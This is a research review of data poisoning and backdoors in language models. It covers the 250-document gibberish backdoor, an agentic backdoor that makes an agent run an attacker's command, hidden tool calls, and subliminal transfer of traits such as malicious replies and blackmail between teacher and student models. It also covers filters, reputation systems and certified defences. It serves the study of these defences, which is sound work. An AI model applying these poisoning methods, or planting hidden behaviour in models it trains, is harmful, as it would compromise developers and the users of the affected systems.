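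Honest users need many interactions, though. For a simple game in which users do each other favours, Christiano suggests that plausible settings would require tens of thousands of interactions per user, and that better bounds might reduce this to hundreds. A later version with the same title (Christiano, 2016) covers resources whose quality changes over time, which would include a supplier that turns bad. Its method approaches the best possible behaviour after a constant number of interactions per user.

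Neither version solves the problem of a single, very harmful betrayal. In the 2014 results, every bound is proportional to L, so allowing for a betrayal 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary loss makes the guarantee 1,000 times weaker. Christiano discusses a user who physically assaults another, which never happens between honest users. Ideally, a bound would limit each dishonest user to a few such acts, however long the system runs, but Christiano leaves this as an open question.

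The other gap is that the 2014 analysis assumes users can verify who they are dealing with. Christiano concedes that the bounds are too loose to discourage an attacker from creating many accounts. The suggested remedy is for a new user to deposit at least L before each interaction with an established one and get it back if the interaction goes well. The deposit would cover both the first betrayal and the extra accounts. This is easy to imagine for online purchases, but a corrupted training set could do more damage than any individual rater could afford to insure.

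Resnick and Sami start newcomers with almost no influence, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, while Christiano's algorithm starts them with full trust, so the people they deal with are harmed if they turn out to be dishonest.

### Reputation without an answer key

In all these methods, somebody eventually learns the outcome of each decision. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, has no outcomes to check ratings against. Contributors write notes about misleading posts, and other contributors rate how helpful the notes are. X's algorithm favours notes that people with different political views find helpful, but otherwise gives every rater the same influence on a note's estimated quality.

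Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose a model that learns a weight for each rater. It treats a rating as the sum of the rater's usual generosity, the effect of political agreement, some noise, and

w × q

where q is the note's quality and w measures how strongly this rater's scores follow quality. The existing model sets w to 1 for everyone. The new one estimates w and q together, so raters gain influence by agreeing with quality estimates that the raters themselves produced.

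On real data, trusting the raters whose behaviour the model predicts best gave the most weight to the most partisan raters, because a person who always votes with one side is very predictable.

The researchers used 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. In one test, they replaced the ratings of 1,000 to 100,000 raters with partisan votes, random votes or constant approval. The average weight of the corrupted raters fell to roughly 0.5 to 0.6, while that of honest raters stayed at 1 or slightly above. The weights separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.96.

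Those raters were bad throughout, but a second test comes closer to abuse of honestly earned trust. The researchers picked raters with at least 50 genuine ratings, put them into 100 groups, and had each group give the lowest rating to good notes from the other political side. The table shows the average squared shift in the estimated quality of those notes, in standardised units.

| Raters and target notes per group | Shift with equal weights | Shift with learned weights | Reduction |
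|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.146 | 0.104 | 29% |
| 40 | 0.235 | 0.144 | 39% |
| 80 | 0.329 | 0.226 | 31% |

The learned weights helped least against the smallest attack, probably because each attacker gave only about 10 false ratings, which barely affect a long record. Under the formula for w, a good record decays slowly. Suppose a rater follows quality exactly on 90 notes and then votes the opposite way on 10 others of equally extreme quality. Apart from a correction that pulls the figure towards 1, the rater's weight is (90 − 10)/100, or 0.8. With 490 honest ratings beforehand, it would be 0.96, so the rater would still have nearly full influence after 10 false ratings.

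On the other hand, a good record adds little influence in this model. The rater at the 99th percentile has only 1.45 times the standard influence, so the narrow range of weights works like a cap. The narrow range also protects bad raters, since even the one at the first percentile keeps about half the standard influence.

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that someone who understands the formula could rate honestly on many notes and then exploit that reputation on a few. A coordinated group could also shift the quality estimates the model uses to evaluate everyone. One of their suggestions is to give recent ratings more weight. If only the last 20 ratings counted, 10 dishonest ratings after a long honest record would reduce a rater's weight to zero. But 20 honest ratings would then restore it completely, so an adversary could repeat the cycle.

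### Buying a record instead of earning it

Earning a good record takes time, but an adversary can fake one where accounts are easy to open. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies ERC-8004, a protocol launched in January 2026 that lets AI agents look up each other's ratings on a blockchain before doing business. Owners may not rate their own agents, but nothing stops them from opening another account and rating them from there.

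The protocol accepts ratings that are not on a common scale, so a single extreme rating can move an agent's mean score. A median would resist that, but an attacker with enough accounts could move the median too, and accounts cost very little.

| Blockchain | Median cost of manipulating a reputation | Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | Rated agents with no valid feedback once those reviews are removed |
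|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 5.5 cents | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 0.42 cents | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 0.27 cents | 90.6% | 86.8% |

At these prices, punishing a betrayal achieves little because the culprit can start again under a new name. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) concludes that limits on how fast reputation grows, and rules that make it easier to lose than to gain, work only if identities cost something. Starting newcomers at the lowest reputation removes the advantage of switching accounts, but it also disadvantages honest newcomers, as in the influence limiter.

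In Prost's own design, people stake reputation on their assessments of scientific papers, and accounts rank according to their weakest signal instead of their average. In simulations, fake accounts and collusion rings lost rank once they went beyond small-scale manipulation, but the ranking of honest accounts also matched their quality less closely. Criticism was rarely settled because the necessary evidence was seldom available, and a stake is not much of a deterrent if the truth it depends on is rarely established.

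*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) bases ratings on payments to make fake records expensive. Suppose a buyer has paid $10 to provider A, which it trusts, and a second buyer has paid $6 to A and $50 to provider B. In the simplest version, B's rating for the first buyer is limited by the smallest of these amounts, $6. An attacker who owns B could create the second buyer and have it pay B $50 for little more than the transaction fee, because the attacker keeps the money, but would lose the $6 paid to A.

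This was tested on 66 million payments by software agents over 157 days. Manipulating the ratings in the version that best predicted buyers' choices cost an attacker 20 per cent of what the targeted buyers had spent, compared with 0.9 per cent for a standard method that recommends what similar buyers use. The protection therefore depends on how much buyers spend. The average buyer spent about $37, so targeting one would cost only about $7.50.

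The proof also assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already pays, so it doesn't cover a supplier that earns a buyer's business honestly and then abuses it. Anduin makes it costly for strangers to appear trustworthy, but such a supplier could make fake records cheap again. If A turned bad, it could accept payments from fake buyers and quietly return the money, and those buyers could then raise the rating of any newcomer A chose.

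### Can a program build up a good record?

Westwood's AI survey respondent passed 99.8 per cent of quality checks. If its failures were independent, it would pass 100 checks in a row about 82 per cent of the time, so even a long record of passed checks would be weak evidence that a person was doing the work.

Westwood tested only one-off checks, not persistent identities or the signals available to a whole platform. A platform that follows accounts for months could compare payment details, devices and working hours, and notice when hundreds of accounts answer similarly. Losing a verified account with a long history would also hurt an adversary more than failing one survey. The 99.8 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often a program could deceive a well-run labelling platform.

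These signals are most useful for detecting one person behind many accounts. They are less useful against a real firm that has done good work under its own name and then decides to corrupt a few labels, because the firm has no false identity to detect. The same is true of a deceptive AI teacher that the developer itself selected and runs.

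## Why can a few corrupted examples matter when the average is safe?

A firm that wants a student to fail on particular inputs may need to corrupt only a few labels. Most of the guarantees described so far, including the error floors, bound average error, which hardly changes when a model fails only on rare inputs. A fraction of corrupted data that does little harm to average accuracy may therefore be far more than enough to create a backdoor.

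### How a backdoor escapes an average

An average weights each input by how often it normally occurs. Suppose a model behaves well except when the prompt contains a certain phrase, and then it always fails. If ordinary users type that phrase once in a million prompts, these failures raise the average error by 0.0001 percentage points, which no realistic test would detect. But an adversary who can send prompts, or place text where the model will read it, can use the phrase as often as they like.

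In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes a software agent run an attacker's command when a particular cue appears. Before the final stages of training, their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for an unpoisoned model of the same size. On a separate test without the cue, the finished agents never issued the command.

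General damage does depend on the adversarial fraction of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on different shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative loss was roughly Cε^a, where ε is the corrupted share and C and a are constants for a given model and length of training. If the training objective changes smoothly with ε, a should in theory be 2, so a tenth of the corruption would do a hundredth of the damage. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare but informative examples in the data. Diluting the corruption still reduces this kind of harm for any positive exponent.

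### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that dilution with clean text did not reduce the harm. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, they trained some models on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents intended to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

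The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest model. The backdoor also took hold at similar points in training across model sizes, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

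A likely reason is that no clean data contradicted the backdoor. In the earlier example, where a question appeared in one of every 10,000 training examples, the adversary had to match every true answer with a false one, so the number of false answers grew with the dataset. When the backdoor is triggered by an invented phrase, there are no true answers to match. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues note, and this may offset any dilution that does occur.

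The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a cue, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. At every size, the attack's success rate passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is at least 5 per cent of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1 per cent of the largest. According to a formula they fitted to these results, a hundredfold larger dataset requires only about a sixth more poisoned examples. They found a similar result when fine-tuning a Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a cue.

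The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only if the training settings stay the same. One of these settings is the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model's parameters. With 1,000 examples, 20 poisoned ones were enough at the highest learning rate tested, but 90 were necessary at the lowest.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors at different rates. In continued pretraining, the German-switching backdoor faded slowly. When the poisoned examples all came at the start of the Llama model's fine-tuning, 100,000 later clean examples reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. About 100 corrective examples, in which the model answered German questions in English, brought GPT-3.5's success rate below 30 per cent. But the researchers had to know what the backdoor did to write these examples, and a developer usually wouldn't know.

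Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and did not filter out the poisoned documents before training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model they tested was much smaller than the leading models, and that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data.

### Harder behaviours and larger numbers

Later experiments suggest that the 250-document figure is specific to the gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues tested whether a poisoned agent would issue a working command after several further stages of clean training. With 250 planted documents, agents of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters never did. With 2,500, the success rate was at most 1.4 per cent, even though one success in 32 attempts at a prompt was enough. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the text, roughly 500,000 documents, raised the largest model's success rate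 to 92.7 per cent with the more effective of two cues. On a single attempt, it was 50.9 per cent.

Clean fine-tuning did not remove this backdoor, which had a success rate of 92.0 per cent after the first stage and 92.7 per cent after the last. Unlike the corrective examples for GPT-3.5, these stages did not directly contradict the planted behaviour.

These results don't settle whether the number of documents stays constant for harder behaviours. With 50,000 documents and the less effective cue, the success rate was 0.6 per cent for the smallest model, 20.8 per cent for the middle one and 0.8 per cent for the largest. Each figure comes from a single training run, and runs with the same settings differed greatly.

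*SilentCall* (2026) tested more directly whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters more, by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to make hidden tool calls. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and backdoors began to work often at about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is weaker evidence than the GPT-3.5 results, where it varied a hundredfold.

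| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Too few | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 100 | 250 |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 | Answering in German | Fewer than about 50 | 50 to 90 |
| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | Hidden tool calls | Fewer than 750 | About 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining | Running a command | 2,500 | About 500,000, for the largest model and the better cue |

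Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 600 requests to name a bird, all from a user called Michael and all answered with names not used since the nineteenth century. Afterwards, at most 10 per cent of the models' answers to Michael's other questions sounded as if they came from that century. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names, the figure rose to 72 per cent for one model and 77 per cent for another, while other users still got modern answers.

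Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. In the poisoned data, the old-fashioned answers go with both the name Michael and the task of naming birds, and the model tends to link them to the task. When the data also includes modern answers to the same task, only the name can explain the difference. The attack still needed enough poisoned examples, and the effect almost disappeared with 100 instead of 600 in a dataset of the same total size.

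A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training a small model on it alone could find nothing wrong, because the backdoor might appear only when a model trains on the batch together with honest data of the same kind.

### How much a filter has to catch

A filter's recall is the share of corrupted examples that it removes. If an adversary submits m poisoned documents and the student can withstand c of them, the filter needs a recall of at least

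1 − c/m

One hundred documents were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor. If an adversary submitted 2,500, the filter would have to remove 96 per cent of them to leave 100. Fine-tuning can require much higher recall because fewer examples are enough to plant a backdoor.

| Poisoned examples submitted | Recall needed to leave 100 | Recall needed to leave 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 99% |
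| 2,500 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% | 99.96% |

The formula does not depend on the size of the corpus. If 2,500 documents are poisoned, they make up 0.025 per cent of a corpus of 10 million and 0.00025 per cent of a corpus of a billion. The filter has to remove 2,400 of them in either case, so a developer who judges safety by the poisoned fraction would be wrong to consider the larger corpus a hundred times safer. TraceGuard's average recall of 98.4 per cent would be enough for up to 6,250 poisoned documents if it caught every attack equally well, but its recall varied between attacks.

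Corpus size does affect how much clean data a filter discards. The largest model trained by Souly and colleagues saw about 260 million documents, assuming 1,000 tokens per document. A filter that wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean documents would discard about 2.6 million of them to catch 2,400 poisoned ones.

Random checks are of little use at this scale. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned documents, a reviewer would have to read about 3.1 million documents. A developer can instead measure the filter's recall by planting test documents. If the filter catches all of 74 randomly chosen test documents, its recall on documents of that kind is at least 96 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing recall of at least 99.96 per cent with the same confidence requires it to catch all of about 7,500. But the result covers only attacks that resemble the test documents,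 and an adversary who finds one kind of document that passes can submit many more like it.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting text in website comments, using saved copies of web pages, and measured what ordinary data cleaning would do to it. The quality filters rejected 94.5 per cent of the pages that still contained the planted text after extraction, close to the 96 per cent recall in the example. But they also rejected about 93 per cent of pages with ordinary comments, so by the earlier formula they reduced the odds that a page was adversarial by only about a quarter.

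An adversary can make up for such losses by submitting more. Graf and colleagues estimate that 0.13 per cent of attempts would pass every stage and reach the training data, so getting 250 pages through would take about 190,000 attempts, which they consider feasible. It is unclear whether 250 such pages would be enough, because the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens.

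Graf and colleagues also planted comments that favoured one company over another. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the resulting bias, and a model about ten times larger kept less than 15 per cent. But larger models were more vulnerable in Hu and colleagues' experiments, so the effect of size seems to depend on what the adversary plants and how they plant it.

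Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall, and that poison written as ordinary prose gives them little to detect. Limiting how much each source can contribute would help by reducing the number of poisoned documents submitted. With a limit of 100 documents per source, an adversary would need 25 sources to submit 2,500, which is not much of an obstacle where accounts are cheap.

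### Poisoned preferences

Developers also train chatbots on comparisons in which a person or model marks the better of two replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model on these comparisons, then trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

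The number of corrupted comparisons an adversary needs depends on what the honest ones cover. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 honest comparisons between a short and a long reply, and 900 favour the short one. A simple model of preferences learns the proportions in the data. To make it favour the long reply 90 per cent of the time, the adversary has to add 8,000 comparisons that favour the long reply. If only ten honest comparisons concern reply length, and nine favour the short reply, 80 are enough. If there are none, a handful may be enough. This is why the number needed for a backdoor can stay constant while the number needed to reverse a common preference grows with the dataset.

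Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) derive general limits on the number of comparisons an adversary must add to make a trained model behave almost exactly as the adversary wants, in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. For RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the limits depend on the amount and distribution of honest data, the number of situations and actions the model has to learn, and how closely the adversary wants to match its target. With the penalty, its strength and the distance between the target and the starting model replace the number of situations and actions. For DPO, the limits depend on the size of the honest dataset and the parameters of the target and starting models.

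Their results suggest that DPO resists distant targets better than RLHF does, because it tends to stay closer to the starting model. The analysis assumes simple models and an adversary that fully knows the learning problem and can find a pair of replies that differ in any way it chooses.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a defence for the case where the adversary can only reverse existing comparisons, and at most K of them. In their simplified version of DPO, reversing a comparison shifts its gradient by a fixed amount,

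s = β × (distance between the two replies' features)

where β is a training setting and the features are lists of numbers that describe the replies. The developer can calculate s without knowing whether anyone reversed the comparison, because the distance is the same either way. The defence, Trim-K, drops the K comparisons with the highest scores. A softer version gives them less weight. Neither tries to identify the corrupted comparisons, so an adversary gains nothing by making its labels look plausible.

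With N comparisons in total, S the sum of the K highest scores and δ the next highest, Yang and colleagues prove that the average gradient differs from that of ordinary DPO on clean data by at most

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

The first term covers the honest information lost by trimming, and the second covers reversed comparisons that remain. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons and K is 100. The top 100 each score 0.2 and the rest each score 0.05. Without a defence, reversing the top 100 could shift the gradient by 0.002. Trimming reduces the adversary's maximum effect to 0.0005, but the lost information could add up to 0.0025.

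The total, 0.003, is worse than the limit without any defence. It always is, because its first term includes the undefended limit, S/N. Trimming therefore helps only if the model would have learned much the same from the dropped comparisons as from the ones kept. In experiments on three public datasets, trimming was most useful when the adversary had reversed high-scoring comparisons, and the softer version gave a smoother trade-off between robustness and lost information.

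Yang and colleagues also use the gradient limit to bound how far the model's parameters can move. In their simplified setting, this limits how much the model's reply to any prompt can change, even a rare one, which a limit on average error cannot do. However, the bound can be very loose, and the developer has to know K.

### Certified defences

A certified defence proves that changing any k training examples would not alter the model's answer to a particular input. In the best-known method, the developer splits the training data into separate parts, called shards, trains a model on each, and takes the most popular answer. A fixed rule has to assign each example to a shard, so that adding one example doesn't move the others.

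Suppose there are 11 shards, and eight models answer yes and three answer no. A corrupted example affects only one shard. At worst it changes that model's vote, which reduces the lead by two. After two corrupted examples in different shards the vote could be six to five, and after three it could be five to six. The answer is therefore certain to survive two changes. In general, if the leading answer has V₁ votes and the next has V₂, it survives k changes when

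V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

If the data is already corrupted, an eight-to-three vote means that the answer would have been the same without the corruption, as long as it involved at most two examples. This holds whether or not the prompt contains a backdoor's cue.

To certify an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the developer would need at least 501 shards, all in agreement. Splitting the 260 billion training tokens of the largest model in the study by Souly and colleagues that way would give each shard about 519 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, less than a twentieth the size of the smallest model in the study. If each shard instead holds all the data from one source, an eight-to-three vote withstands two corrupt sources, however many examples they supply.

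Splitting training data into many small parts can greatly reduce accuracy. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that, on a network of scientific papers, using 100 parts reduced accuracy to just over 20 per cent, even without an attack. Semi-supervised learning, which also uses unlabelled examples, restored it to between 70 and 80 per cent. When the adversary could change links between papers as well as labels, the method could use only about ten parts and certified hardly any answers against even one change.

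The voting rule can also underestimate robustness, because it assumes that one corrupted example can completely control a shard's model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information from inside the networks to calculate how robust they are to changed labels. If changing a model's vote in the 11-shard example took at least three false labels, reversing the result would take at least nine.

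Chatbots are harder to certify because they write one token at a time, and a change to one token can affect everything after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes between preventing any change and preventing a particular harmful output. Suppose six of ten models vote for the word "pay", four for "hold" and none for "delete". One corrupted example could produce a tie between "pay" and "hold". Making "delete" win would take at least four, since the adversary would have to take votes from both other words.

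With this approach, Ghitu and Wicker certified some of an agent's tool calls against changes to up to 0.5 per cent of its training data. In preference training, they certified sequences of eight tokens against any change. Splitting the data and voting also reduced the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from 40–48 per cent to below 6 per cent. The main drawback is that every model in the ensemble has to process every token when the chatbot is in use. These guarantees cover data added after pretraining. If all the models start from the same backdoored pretrained model, they may all vote for the same wrong answer.

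Other methods certify a single model. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates a range for each parameter that contains every value an adversary could give it, and updates the ranges at each training step. It certifies an answer if all parameters within those ranges produce the same one. The ranges can become too wide to be useful. If an adversary can shift a parameter by up to 0.002 at each step, the range extends at least 2 units either way after 1,000 steps, even when no actual set of corrupted examples could push in the same direction every time.

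*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this looseness by treating the corruption, the whole of training and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it gives the worst possible attack, so the certificate is exact for a given starting point and order of the data. The method is limited by the computation it needs, and the researchers have demonstrated it only on small linear models.

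## Can data with nothing visibly wrong still carry a teacher's corruption?

A certificate against a few changed examples does not help when one teacher writes every example. That teacher can pass on a trait even if every label is correct and nothing in the data mentions the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in 2025. When the journal *Nature* published their work in April 2026, Nature Asia (2026) concluded in *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* that developers need more thorough safety checks.

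### A preference carried by numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. A system prompt gives the teacher a trait, for example by telling it that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
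4. The student, a copy of the same model without the prompt, trains on the remaining sequences.
5. The researchers ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The table shows results from two later papers, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026).

| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Student | Comparison |
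|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers owls (Liu and colleagues) | Number sequences | 30.7% | 1.1% before training |
| Gives malicious replies (Liu and colleagues) | Number sequences | 29.5% | 0.0% before training |
| Counts letters accurately (Dubiński and colleagues) | Answers to unrelated instructions | 44.1% | 26.6% with an ordinary teacher |
| Answers in French if the prompt contains a female name (Dubiński and colleagues) | Number sequences | 23.5% | 0.0% with a male name |
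| Cheats at chess (Dubiński and colleagues) | Number sequences | 58.3% | At most 7.3% with other teachers |

In the letter-counting experiment, both students trained on answers to the same 11,000 prompts with the same settings, and the only difference was whether the teacher had practised counting letters. With a different fine-tuning set-up, the student's accuracy rose to 59.8 per cent.

The French and chess students learned from the teacher's text and from the probabilities it gave to the 32 most likely next tokens, which a filter that reads only the text would not see. The French backdoor also passed to the student through text alone, but this took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000. Its rate peaked at 17.0 per cent, then fell to 8.5 per cent. In another experiment, the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. A student trained on the text alone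 learned the format of the answers but nothing about their values.

The original study found the effect with images, code and written reasoning as well as numbers, according to Xie and Hu (2026) in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, added seven more tasks, including summaries of news stories. Those summaries transmitted a preference for whales almost every time but did not transmit one for giraffes.

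### Why copying numbers moves the student towards the teacher

"We don't know exactly how it works," Cloud told IBM in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, but a small example shows why it is possible.

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its preference for owls is a + 3b, and its tendency to favour sevens in number sequences is a + b. Training the teacher to favour owls moves its weights in the direction that raises a + 3b fastest, say to a = 1 and b = 3. This raises its preference for owls to 10 and, as a side effect, its tendency to favour sevens to 4.

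A student with the same starting weights now copies the numbers. It has to raise a + b to 4, and gradient descent does this by moving both weights equally, to a = 2 and b = 2. Its preference for owls is then 2 + 6 = 8, or 80 per cent of the teacher's, although it has seen nothing about owls.

In a different model, a + b might still measure the leaning towards sevens while a − b measures the preference for owls. A student built on that model would copy the numbers just as well, but its preference for owls would stay at 0.

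The transfer in the first model does not depend on a lucky choice of signs. Let g be the gradient of the number habit and h the gradient of the trait, both at the shared starting weights. If the teacher took a small step of size c along h, its number habit changed by c(g · h). A student that takes a small step of size η to copy this change shifts its own trait by

ηc(g · h)²

A square is never negative, so the step cannot push the student away from the trait. It has no effect only if g · h is zero, which means the trait did not affect the numbers. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general theorem, which Egan and colleagues restate, that one small enough step of gradient descent on the teacher's output on any topic moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

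The theorem covers a single step of plain gradient descent and does not establish how much of the trait transfers over a long training run. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports language-model experiments in which plain gradient descent failed to transfer preferences. They transferred only with optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step for each parameter separately.

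Blank and colleagues offer a more specific account for language models. A prompt about loving cats shifts the model's activations in a roughly constant direction. Adding that direction to a teacher without the prompt was enough to transmit the preference, and removing it from a teacher with the prompt prevented nearly all of the transfer. The student learns a similar direction, and undoing the change along it removed more than half of the student's new behaviour. The direction affects what the model writes about cats, which a filter can remove, but it also affects details such as the choice of digits, which mean nothing to a reader and are specific to that network.

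This account also helps predict which traits will transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested on one model, adding the direction did not make the model prefer the animal, and no student learned to prefer any of those four.

### How small differences add up

Liu and colleagues explain how a signal too weak to notice in any one example can change the student. For a reply r, they define the preference gap as

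G = log P(r | biased prompt) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt)

where the average is over several neutral prompts. A positive gap means that the reply is more likely from a teacher with the trait. They prove that the gap is positive on average in a biased teacher's own output whenever the prompt changes that output at all.

Suppose the owl prompt raises the chance that the next number is a seven from 10 to 12 per cent. A seven then has a gap of ln(0.12/0.10), or 0.18, and any other number has a gap of ln(0.88/0.90), or −0.02. So 88 per cent of the numbers point slightly away from the trait, but the average gap is still positive, at 0.002. If the numbers are independent, 10,000 sequences of ten numbers have a total gap of about 210, with a standard deviation of about 21. When colluding machines add a small constant bias to their updates, the bias likewise accumulates faster than the random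 variation.

To follow this through training, the team chose a trait direction, which is the difference between how the model represents the biased prompt and the neutral ones. They measured the student's drift, or how far it had moved in that direction. After any number of updates,

drift = S + N

where S adds up the preference gaps, weighted by how strongly each update moves the model in the trait direction, and N is everything else. The drift must be positive if S is larger than the size of N. That is close to bookkeeping, so the measurements matter more than the theorem. For a single update, the correlation between an example's gap and the student's movement was weak, between 0.05 and 0.27. After 200 updates, the correlation between the average gap in a dataset and the drift was between 0.77 and 0.85, although each of those figures comes from only ten training runs.

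### Correct labels are not enough

Subliminal learning makes correctness the wrong thing for a trust filter to estimate, because every label can be correct.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this directly. Its teachers had a prompt about a favourite animal and wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers removed every solution that had a wrong final answer or mentioned the animal. The remaining data was 100 per cent pure, measured by final answers, and the teachers had written all of it.

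The probability that a student named the teacher's animal still rose by an average of 3.32 percentage points during training. It fell by 0.17 points when the solutions came from a neutral teacher. One Gemma model accounts for most of the average rise. Its probability rose by 13.32 points, while the other four models averaged 0.82. The students' math scores improved by 23.0 points, so a developer who looked only at the task would have considered the training a success.

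A teacher can pass on a trait without being told to. Some prompts in these experiments tell the teacher to express its love of the animal in its answers, so those cases are weaker evidence. But the letter-counting teacher had no such prompt. It had only been trained on another task, and its ordinary answers carried some of the skill. A developer could therefore pass on a flaw by accident, using a teacher that was never told to spread it.

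### When transfer weakens or fails

The main limit is that the teacher and student usually have to start from the same base model. The original study found no transfer otherwise. Liu and colleagues tested this with three models. To make transfer between different models more likely, they selected the 10,000 sequences, out of 40,000, with the largest preference gap as measured using the student.

| Student | Prefers owls: teacher from the same base | Prefers owls: highest with another base | Malicious replies: same base | Malicious replies: highest with another base |
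|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 2.1% | 45.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama | 6.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Gemma | 29.3% | 2.1% | 8.2% | 0.4% |

The Llama comparison is uninformative because Llama acquired hardly any malicious behaviour even from a teacher built on its own base model. The other five comparisons show a large difference. Letter counting gave the same result. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for its control, although direct training on the task raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9 per cent.

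*Phantom Transfer*, a 2026 paper by Draganov and colleagues, nevertheless reports transfer across model families despite defences that clean the data.

Filtering can also fail between related models for other reasons. Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has different starting weights. The student picked up two of the teacher's habits, doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. Dropping the 734 prompts out of 10,000 that involved dates had almost no effect on the doubts, but keeping those prompts and replacing their replies with another model family's eliminated the doubts. Likewise, dropping 540 prompts that involved role-play had almost no effect on the blackmail, but replacing their replies eliminated it. Google DeepMind counts the different starting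 weights as evidence against subliminal learning here. Mild forms of the behaviour may have remained in the data, or the student may have inferred what kind of assistant would write such replies.

The effect also depends on the training method. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate sizes of this addition and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. The original study also reported transfer in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. These results therefore do not show whether training all the weights would protect a leading model.

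Changing the system prompt can hide the trait. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training. With no system prompt, the figure was 12.9 per cent, close to the original model's 8.9. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. An overseer who tests with the wrong prompt could also miss a trait that appears in use.

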